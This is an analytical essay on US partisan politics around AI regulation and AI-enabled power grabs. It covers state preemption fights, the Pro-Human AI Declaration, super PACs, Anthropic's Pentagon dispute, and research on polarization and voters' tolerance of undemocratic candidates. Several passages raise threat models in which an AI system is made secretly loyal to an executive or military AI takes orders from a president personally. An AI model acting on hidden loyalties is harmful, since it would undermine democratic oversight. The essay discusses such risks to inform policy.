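Politicians from both parties have also voted together on who may regulate AI. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to use Trump's main budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the House passed a version with a ten-year moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the moratorium. Maria Cantwell of Washington was among the Democrats who had worked against it.

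The vote total exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. The others could have had different reasons for their votes. A senator might have wanted to protect children or musicians in her own state, defend states' rights in general, or have the country regulate AI much more strictly. They only had to agree that the moratorium was a bad idea, while passing a bill that imposed a particular safeguard would have required much more agreement.

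Voters seem to share the Senate's view. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half of all voters wanted states to be free to act until Congress passed its own rules. The institute notes that proposals to override state laws have kept coming back despite the Senate's vote.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

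People from both political camps endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles that came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January and was published in March. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Trade unions, evangelical leaders and the Institute for Family Studies also signed.

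One of the declaration's five sections, "Avoiding Concentration of Power", opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts of AI companies and exemptions from oversight, and calls for broad sharing of the economic benefits. It also asks for democratic support for major changes in work, society and civic life, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". A final principle warns against AI development that would permanently limit humanity's choices about its future.

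Most of the section is about companies. The phrase about government decree could apply to a president, and a later section calls for AI to be free from "authoritarian interests". But the declaration has no rule about whose orders an AI system used by a soldier or an official should follow. Its "AI Loyalty" principle covers professions such as medicine and law, where an AI system would have to serve the patient or client.

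This vagueness probably helped the declaration attract both sides. Signatories only had to agree with the "spirit" of its principles, and one signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said the mechanisms for keeping AI competitive would need more detail before they could become policy. The endorsements still matter, because a conservative who hears about concentrated power from Bannon or Beck has less reason to assume that opposing it is a Democratic cause. But neither of them holds office, and a broadcaster risks less by agreeing to a principle than a senator would by voting to restrict his own party's president.

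### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The institute brought Bannon together with Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the American left, at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes both men attacking the power of AI companies. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

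Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China and about how to respond to AI. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. These plans are hard to combine because a treaty requires some cooperation with the Chinese government, and Bannon wanted as little contact with it as possible.

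Sanders criticised Congress under both parties, but he also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". A Republican who heard only that remark might see the event as another attack on the president. Bannon's presence could reduce that impression for people who saw the whole event, but news reports and video clips might not include both speakers.

### Whether agreement has produced shared bills

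The alliance between Sanders and Bannon had not produced a shared bill by the time of the assembly. Sanders announced that he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the progressive members of the House, would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Bannon's support might help them find a Republican sponsor, but he cannot introduce or vote for a bill himself.

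Democrats and Republicans have written other AI bills together. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz sponsored with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It became law in May 2025 after passing the House by 409 votes to 2.

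These examples show that the parties can still legislate on AI together, but the act that became law addresses a harm almost nobody defends. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal is closer to the concerns about advanced AI, and independent testing might help uncover a secret loyalty in an AI system. But neither measure limits whose orders an AI system may follow, and neither do the policies that Engagious tested. Agreement on concentrated power has so far led to more declarations than legislation, and the legislation has dealt with easier subjects.

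### Britain and the European Union

Parties elsewhere have also found common ground on AI, at least among politicians. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a public institute to test advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute, renaming it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The European Parliament approved the European Union's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with the main centre-left and centre-right groups in favour. The act bans some uses of AI that could help a government control its citizens, such as certain kinds of social scoring. But it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its supporters did not have to agree on whose orders military AI should follow.

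## Why warnings of AI power grabs can look aimed at one side

Rules on AI can unite the parties or split them. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, some of the Republicans who had argued against that law voted for limits on facial recognition. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff compare these laws with others from Idaho and Illinois to find out what divides the parties. They name four partisan triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into.

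They also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 7,355 they invited, 129 replied, about 84 of them Republicans and 43 Democrats. In this group, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The social and ethical risks of AI were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

A survey this small can miss large disagreements, and the true gap on that last question could have been as wide as 22 points. The 2% who replied may also have been unusually interested in AI, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they show how legislators avoided or survived a partisan fight but not how often one killed a bill.

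### Whom each camp fears

Idaho's law concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters of the 2019 bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. He dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept the requirement to make its workings public. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

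In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but two years later a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report the race of the people they rejected and hired. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators agree more easily about a new problem that technology creates than about an existing dispute that it makes worse.

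People have argued about concentrated power for about as long as politics has existed, and each camp already suspects someone of seeking it. Many Democrats fear billionaires and a president who ignores legal limits. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then led the new administration's effort to cut federal agencies. Someone with this fear would see an AI-enabled power grab as an extension of what is already happening.

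Many conservatives fear that technology companies will silence them. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, while he was still president. A company whose AI answers most people's questions could influence opinion far less visibly. The politics of the companies' staff add to the suspicion. *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future*, Joel Kotkin's 2026 essay in spiked, cites a count in which employees of leading AI firms had given $2 million to Democrats that year, almost ten times what they gave to Republicans.

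Other conservatives and libertarians worry more about the regulator. An agency that licensed AI models could decide who was allowed to build them, and the largest companies could help write its rules to keep out competitors. Voters would find it even harder to remove a global regulator.

Each of these fears corresponds to a danger that researchers take seriously, but a researcher who describes only one danger will sound like part of the camp that already fears it.

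The camps agree most about companies, which is why Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders could share a stage, but they disagree about who is in charge. Many on the left think Trump and the technology billionaires are allies. Kotkin thinks the companies are the stronger party and calls Trump "clearly cowed". If Torges is right that most of the danger involves heads of government, the camps agree mainly about the smaller part of it.

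Careful wording can't fully keep warnings about AI power grabs from sounding partisan. The head of government most likely to seize power is always the one in office, because he already commands the army and the agencies. In 2026 the US president is a Republican, so an accurate warning about presidents sounds like something a Democrat would say, though it would have sounded Republican under Joe Biden. Leaving out the president's name may not help much, since listeners know who he is.

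However, the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, and AI able to replace soldiers and officials might arrive under a successor from either party. This makes the warning sound less like an accusation, but only to listeners who think past the next election.

### Remedies that move power around

Legislators in the survey disagreed more about what to do than about whether to worry. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of giving government more capacity and expertise in AI.

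Going by these answers, almost any safeguard against power grabs would probably look Democratic. But the usual argument about big government does not quite fit here, because the government is one of the actors that might grab power, and a rule that takes power from one such actor often gives some of it to another.

| Approach | Whose power it limits | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government licences for the most capable models | Company leaders | The president and the officials who grant licences |
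| Few rules for AI companies | Officials | Company leaders |
| Letting companies refuse military uses of their AI | The president and the armed forces | Company leaders |
| Military AI that refuses illegal orders | The president | Whoever decides which orders are illegal |

A Republican who distrusts regulators would object to a licensing agency, and in 2026 a Democrat might also worry about it, expecting Trump to appoint the people running it. Under a Democratic president, the Democrat might worry less, while the Republican would distrust the appointees as well as the agency. Having no agency is no more neutral, because an executive could then build an AI system that is secretly loyal to them without anyone checking.

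Weak rules attract votes from both parties, as Illinois's law on telling applicants about AI did. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement is a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step towards a stronger one, while Republicans may accept it because it makes a stronger one less likely. A law requiring AI companies to publish safety information could pass for the same reasons. The parties would then discover their disagreement only when somebody proposed enforcing the law or applying it to the president.

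### Funders and former officials

Colorado's insurance and facial recognition laws attracted different witnesses. At the insurance hearings, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics appeared. Republicans split on the facial recognition bill, which had six academic witnesses, all in favour, and only two witnesses against, from a security trade association and the company Clearview AI.

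Industry can also persuade Republicans to support a new rule. Companies that insure bail payments supported Idaho's bill, because they would have lost business if courts had started using the software to release more defendants. In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to on AI. Both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on AI's ethical and social effects.

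The two Colorado bills differed in subject and remedy as well as in witnesses, so something other than the academics may have changed the vote. Legislators also had no particular reason to connect the academics with a party, an advantage that researchers on AI and concentrated power may lack.

Some of the people who fund and promote work on AI risk have ties to a political party. A large share of the money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and one of the biggest Democratic donors. Anthropic, the AI company most identified with safety, hired Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had both worked on AI policy in Biden's White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulations that would benefit it. Anthropic replied that it agreed with the administration on most of AI policy, and in 2026 it added Chris Liddell,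 a deputy chief of staff from Trump's first term, to its board.

Voters and legislators who cannot judge a technical argument will look at who is making it, even though that doesn't determine whether the warnings are true. A Republican who looks up the funders will find a reason to be suspicious. Democrats may find similar reasons to distrust the other side, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump in 2024.

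### The rival super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns as long as they give none directly to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors.

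The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

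Each network ran one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither was trying to make AI a party issue. Their most expensive fight was in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's main AI safety law. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at about $15 million from Public First for Bores and more than $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

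The best-known candidate for AI safety in 2026 was a New York Democrat. The race was a primary with no Republican opponent, so it was hardly an attack on Republicans. Still, a Republican who followed it might have concluded that AI safety was a Democratic cause, although nobody seems to have polled Republicans about this.

In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either network lost. These results are weak evidence of how AI affected the races, because Democrats did well across the country and won both chambers of Congress. But if Democrats think the nickname helped Andrews win, more of them may try to tie their opponents to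 AI companies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also had a long dispute with the Trump administration about military AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to summarise how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused the day before. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

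Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth argued a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. He and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance at home would violate fundamental rights. It also said the government was punishing it for its views.

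The courts are divided so far. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations that Hegseth had made under different laws. She found it "illegal and baseless" and unlawfully retaliatory (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

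The judges' appointments only partly fit a partisan reading. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, but George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson.

This dispute is the closest real politics has come to the question of whose orders a military AI system should obey, and both sides can claim to be preventing a concentration of power. Anthropic says its terms stop a government from watching its own citizens or letting machines make lethal decisions. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that nobody elected Anthropic and that no contractor should have the power to veto lawful military operations. Someone worried about both presidents and executives could accept parts of each argument. But the public encountered the question as a fight between a Republican administration and one company, which encourages people to choose a side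 before thinking about what the rule should be.

Other politicians' choices could deepen that impression. In June 2026 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor and a frequent opponent of Trump, announced a partnership to use Anthropic's AI in state government (Chakraborty, 2026, *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*). The Republican administration, however, did not fully agree about the company, and a Pentagon official reaffirmed its blacklisting of Anthropic after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

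The dispute does not seem to have led the public to associate Anthropic clearly with either party, since Republicans and Democrats rated its reputation almost equally in 2026. Politicians and people who follow AI closely, whose views shape the public's, may see the company differently.

### Where in government the issue is placed

A new issue usually ends up in an existing policy area, with that area's committees, lobbyists and old arguments. The legislators in the survey disagreed far more about AI in some areas than in others. The table shows the share who thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

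| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | 3 points |

The margin of error on the first gap is about 17 points, so its exact size is uncertain, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is probably real. That difference is a problem for warnings about power grabs, which are largely about soldiers and police. Democrats worried more about autonomous weapons even though Biden was president when the legislators answered, so the gap was not just a reaction to whoever was in command.

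Politicians can sometimes move an issue to a policy area where it gets a better reception, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so it was about more than crime. In Idaho, a civil liberties lobbyist told legislators about a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used for decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That helped turn a bill about defendants into one about how the government uses software on its citizens. A safeguard against power grabs could similarly be a matter for a defence committee, a competition regulator or a constitutional lawyer, and each would bring different allies and opponents.

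Republicans who have resisted the White House over AI have most often appealed to states' rights. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked Congress to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate then removed it. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order could not override the states and pushed for AI rules of his own. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill to make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, and the White House opposed it. *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) describes a party divided over whether to put technology companies or workers and consumers first.

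There are reasonable arguments for and against preemption, where a federal law or rule overrides state laws. Supporters say that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country down against China. Opponents say that Congress has passed little to replace the state laws, and that states can respond to harms sooner. People worried about concentrated power might also prefer to leave authority with 50 governments, because that makes it harder for one of them to control everything. But a strong national standard might restrain the largest companies better than a state that depends on them for tax revenue.

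One attempt at compromise shows how hard it is to satisfy both camps. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

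Opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws is also a limited basis for bipartisan agreement on AI and concentrated power. A state can regulate a company that builds AI within its borders, but it cannot control the president's orders to the army. Republicans who defend Utah's right to demand safety plans may not support restrictions on a Republican president.

Control of Congress will soon also affect which side the warnings seem aimed at. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democratic committees could then investigate how a Republican administration uses AI. Their hearings might uncover real abuses, but they would also present the issue as one party questioning the other.

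### Whether leaders could profit from a divided public

So far, the issue has become associated with parties mostly as a side effect of people pursuing other goals. Leaders might also divide the public on purpose. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine when this would benefit them and what happens as AI makes persuasion cheaper.

In the model, a leader needs majority support for a policy and can pay to change the share of people who favour it. Each additional point of opinion costs more to move than the last, so moving opinion 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 10. The leader does not know which policy she will want next year, so an evenly split public is useful to her because a small push produces a majority for either policy.

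Suppose the leader and 80% of the public support a policy, but there is a 50% chance that she will want the opposite next year. Getting her way gives her a payoff of 1,000, and moving opinion by x points reduces her payoff by x². The table shows her expected payoff from next year after that reduction.

| The leader's plan | Cost now | Expected cost next year | Expected gain next year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
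| Never move opinion from 80% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Wait, then move it to 50% if necessary | 0 | 0.5 × 30² = 450 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Move it to 70% now, then to 50% if necessary | 10² = 100 | 0.5 × 20² = 200 | 1,000 | 700 |

Her best plan is to weaken support for a policy she currently favours. If persuasion cost twice as much, the last plan would bring only 400 (1,000 − 600), and she would do better to leave opinion alone. Cheaper persuasion therefore gives her a reason to divide a public that she would otherwise leave mostly united. Kunievsky proves more generally that a single leader who moves opinion at all moves it towards an even split, and at least as far when persuasion is cheaper.

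A rival can reverse the result by giving the present leader a reason to make the public more united. Suppose the next leader always wants the opposite of what this one wants. He would pay up to 1,000 to get his way, enough to move opinion about 31 points, so he could overturn a majority of 80% but not one of 82%. The present leader would then do best to spend a little on raising support to 82%. But if persuasion cost half as much, she would need about 95% support to be safe, and at a quarter of the cost no majority would be safe. When Kunievsky simulated two rivals over a long period, low persuasion costs again drove the public towards an even split.

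These results depend on strong assumptions. Leaders in the model can move opinion in either direction equally easily, opinion does not drift back afterwards, and the party out of power cannot campaign. Voters never resent the manipulation, and a divided country does the leader no harm. Kunievsky offers no evidence that any real leader has reasoned this way, and it would be unfair to use the model to explain Trump's attacks on "doomers" or Democrats' attacks on data centres.

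Polarization in the model also measures only how close the public is to an even split, not the gap between parties. The model doesn't group voters by party, so if they sorted along party lines while total support stayed the same, measured polarization would not change. An official who wanted to escape a limit on his power might find it easier to split voters by party than to persuade the public, since he would only have to convince his own party that the limit was the other side's idea.

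The leader in the model divides the public because she needs a majority. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, she might no longer need one or have a reason to care what the public thinks.

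## Whether keeping out of party conflict is worth the cost

People who warn about AI-enabled power grabs could gain votes in Congress, airtime and volunteers by taking a party's side. Advocates who want both parties to listen may have to turn down that help, and may also feel pressure to speak mildly about whoever they think is most dangerous.

### Nonpartisan, neutral and silent

A group can be nonpartisan without being neutral or keeping quiet, though people often treat the three as the same thing. Suppose a president orders the army's AI systems to take instructions from him personally, bypassing the chain of command. A nonpartisan group can call the order dangerous, as long as it would judge any president by the same standard and doesn't work to get either party elected. A neutral group treats every possible culprit as an equal threat, so it might instead warn about the risks from presidents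 and company executives alike.

Most arguments for staying out of party conflict support being nonpartisan, while most objections are to neutrality or silence. The main exception is the objection that advocates should join a party.

AI safety advocates lose little by staying silent on unrelated subjects. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, then posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to doubt that she believed in the asteroid. The essay argues that advocates should keep fighting for the laws they need but stop voicing opinions in public on housing, immigration and the Middle East. That fits the finding that scientists lose credibility by revealing their politics. But this advice doesn't help when the danger itself involves a politician.

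### What party conflict did for environmentalism

Heninger looked for a benefit from partisanship in environmentalism, where one should be visible if it exists, and did not find one. Total support for environmental spending, which was above 70% in both parties in 1990, fell over the next two decades. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Later presidents relied on agreements that didn't need Senate approval and that their successors could abandon. Barack Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump withdrew from it, and Joe Biden rejoined.

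This is better evidence that partisanship didn't help than that it caused the damage. Congress had less need for new pollution laws once it had passed the first ones, and the parties were moving apart on most other subjects too. Heninger's list of laws also has no category for clean energy subsidies, which make up most of the largest American climate law. According to *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, his main claims are overstated, including the claim that the split was avoidable.

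His evidence on public attention is weaker still. He counted how often books used words such as "ozone" and "acid rain", and found that most became less common or stayed level as the parties divided. Television coverage, by contrast, jumped during Bill Clinton and Al Gore's campaign in 1997. Party leaders can evidently get a subject on the news, even if they also divide the audience.

### How much of the 2022 climate law survived

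Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 with no Republican votes, then undid much of the law's climate programme in July 2025 with no Democratic votes.

The law's designers hoped that local investment would protect it. Latitude Media's *Here's where clean manufacturing dollars are getting spent post-IRA* reports that Republican-held districts received $223 billion of the $289 billion that companies had invested in clean technology factories since late 2022. Most of those districts' representatives voted for the 2025 bill anyway. One explanation, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, is that they thought they were better off supporting Trump's bill even if their districts lost some jobs.

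Their voters gave them little reason to think otherwise. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* describes three 2024 surveys of more than 5,000 people in total. People who lived near a clean energy project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit Biden. Overall, 49% gave their governor at least some credit and 41% gave Biden some. Half of Republicans thought such projects helped their local economy, but that did not make people defend the law behind them. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* adds that few of the workers who benefited had organised to protect the programme.

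The table shows what happened to the main tax credits. It draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its companion paper. The estimates cover periods of eight to ten years.

| Credits for | What Congress did in 2025 | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended them after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
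| New clean power plants | Gave wind and solar much earlier deadlines, but left other sources until 2033 to start building | Saves $152 billion |
| Home solar panels and energy efficiency | Ended them after 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
| Making clean energy parts | Cut them by about half | Saves $49 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept them, with restrictions on foreign involvement | No change |
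| Capturing carbon | Kept them and paid more for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion |
| Clean fuels, including biofuels | Extended them by two years | Costs $26 billion |

The credits that did best had supporters in the party that came to power next. E&E News' *Moderates promised to protect green credits. They folded* notes that Republicans had long supported nuclear power and biofuels. Oil companies can use captured carbon to extract more oil, and the Senate Budget Committee's *One Big Fossil Fuel Handout*, a report attacking the 2025 law, calls the enlarged carbon capture credit a subsidy for them. Canary Media's *Geothermal survives in 'big, beautiful' budget bill* points to the appeal of geothermal plants that can run around the clock.

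Wind and solar had a few Republican defenders too. According to E&E News' *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables*, Senator John Curtis of Utah helped remove a surprise tax on both. CNN (2025) credits Lisa Murkowski and Joni Ernst with removing the tax and giving developers another year to qualify for the full tax credit.

Another possible explanation is cost, because conservative Republicans wanted savings and the credits they cut were mostly the expensive ones. But cost cannot explain why they spent more on carbon capture and biofuels.

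Whether the party-line law was a mistake depends on the alternative. Republicans were not offering to pass a climate law of this size in 2022, so Democrats might have ended up with nothing if they had waited for them. C2ES projects in *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) that the repeal will raise American emissions by 470 million tons, or about 7%, by 2035. Hart argues more optimistically in *A Year Later, Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech* that the surviving support for geothermal, advanced nuclear and energy storage could cut global emissions more than the lost credits would have, if it makes those technologies cheap enough for poorer countries.

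A party-line law can also last. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, passed in 2010 without a Republican vote. In 2017 a bill to repeal parts of it failed in the Senate because three Republicans voted against their leaders. By then, millions of people had insurance they could lose.

### Why limits on a president are harder to protect

A rule against giving the president personal control of military AI stops working as soon as somebody repeals or ignores it, whereas a factory built with a tax credit is still there after Congress repeals the credit. The rule also has no obvious group that would lose money or insurance without it. It makes everyone a little safer, which gives few people a reason to call their senator to defend it.

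The rule would also be harder to pass on party lines. Democrats in 2022 and Republicans in 2025 both used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve taxes and spending by a simple majority. A rule about military orders would not qualify, so under current Senate rules its supporters would need 60 votes if opponents filibustered. If the president vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers. Even with ordinary majorities in both chambers, Democrats would therefore need Republican votes to impose a limit on Trump.

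These hurdles would also protect the rule once it was enacted, because a later Congress would need 60 Senate votes to repeal it. It might remain law longer than a tax credit would. But the president commands the people who have to carry out the rule, and if he ignored it, members of his own party would have to decide whether to stop him.

### Whether voters punish their own side

Politicians are more likely to stand up to their own president if their voters would reward them for it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested how much voters care about democratic rules when defending them means giving up something else they want. A nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans each chose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' parties, policies and personal details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had taken an undemocratic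 position, such as saying that the governor should prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct, or ignore unfavourable rulings from judges appointed by the other party.

Taking such a position cut a candidate's average share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. When the candidates had the combinations of party and policy found in real elections, the drop was only 3.5 points.

People were also more lenient towards their own side. In contests between the parties, 63.1% chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate was undemocratic, and 54.8% did when their own candidate was undemocratic, a loss of about 13% of that candidate's supporters. An undemocratic candidate from the other party lost about 34% of the people who would otherwise have crossed over to vote for him. Democrats and Republicans showed this double standard about equally.

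The researchers explain the result with a simple model. Voters dislike candidates whose policies are far from their own, and they also dislike undemocratic candidates. On a single policy issue, the voters who always choose the more democratic candidate occupy a stretch of the political spectrum with a width of

δ / (α × d)

where δ is how much voters value democracy, α is how much they care about the policy and d is the distance between the candidates' policies. One illustration in the paper uses δ = 2, α = 8 and d = 0.4, which gives a width of 0.625. If voters are spread evenly along a scale from −1 to 1, that is 31% of them. If the candidates move twice as far apart, it falls to 16%, although nobody values democracy any less.

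This is a strong argument for keeping limits on AI out of party conflict. Voters who see a limit as one more thing their party opposes would have even less reason to punish a leader who broke it. But the parties are already far apart on other issues, and AI researchers can do little about that.

Real voters behaved similarly in Montana in 2017. The night before a special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day. Voters crossed party lines to punish him only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by six points.

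Still, a loss of 3.5 points would turn a 52–48 victory into a defeat, so voters can be a real check in close races. The violations in the experiment were also much milder than a coup, and a coup might shock more people into switching sides. On the other hand, a real leader would deny doing anything wrong, which the experiment's invented candidates had no chance to do.

### What makes people less willing to break the rules

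*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, reports the largest attempt to change these attitudes, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. The team collected 252 ideas, chose 25 and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. In the control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 on a 0-to-100 scale. Six of the 25 treatments reduced that support, and four increased it.

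In the most effective treatment, people estimated how many of the other party's supporters favoured undemocratic actions, then saw survey data showing the real, much lower number. This reduced support for such actions by 5.8 points, about a fifth of the starting level. Perhaps people are more willing to break the rules when they think the other side already does. If so, a campaign that describes one party's voters as eager for a strongman could make the other party's voters less committed to the rules.

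Across all the treatments, changes in hostility between the parties were only weakly related to changes in support for undemocratic practices. A message that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict reduced hostility by 10.2 points but increased support for these practices.

These effects were small and came from a single online session. When Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the effects on support for undemocratic practices and political violence about two weeks later, only one remained. They were looking for approaches worth developing and did not expect the effects of one session to last.

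### The case for choosing a party

Advocates who join a party can change what it stands for. Feminists and religious conservatives both did this, and each gained a party that fought for their cause for decades. A field with a few dozen researchers might achieve more as a valued part of one coalition than by keeping cordial but weak ties to two.

In the comments on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argues that safety advocates should have joined the left years ago. The reader says the left already distrusted technology companies, so advocates would have been warier of commercial motives, and fewer would have gone to work for AI companies and helped them race. The essay's author replies that many on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes them odd allies for people who think it may transform the world. The author also names Republicans who worry about AI,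 including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis.

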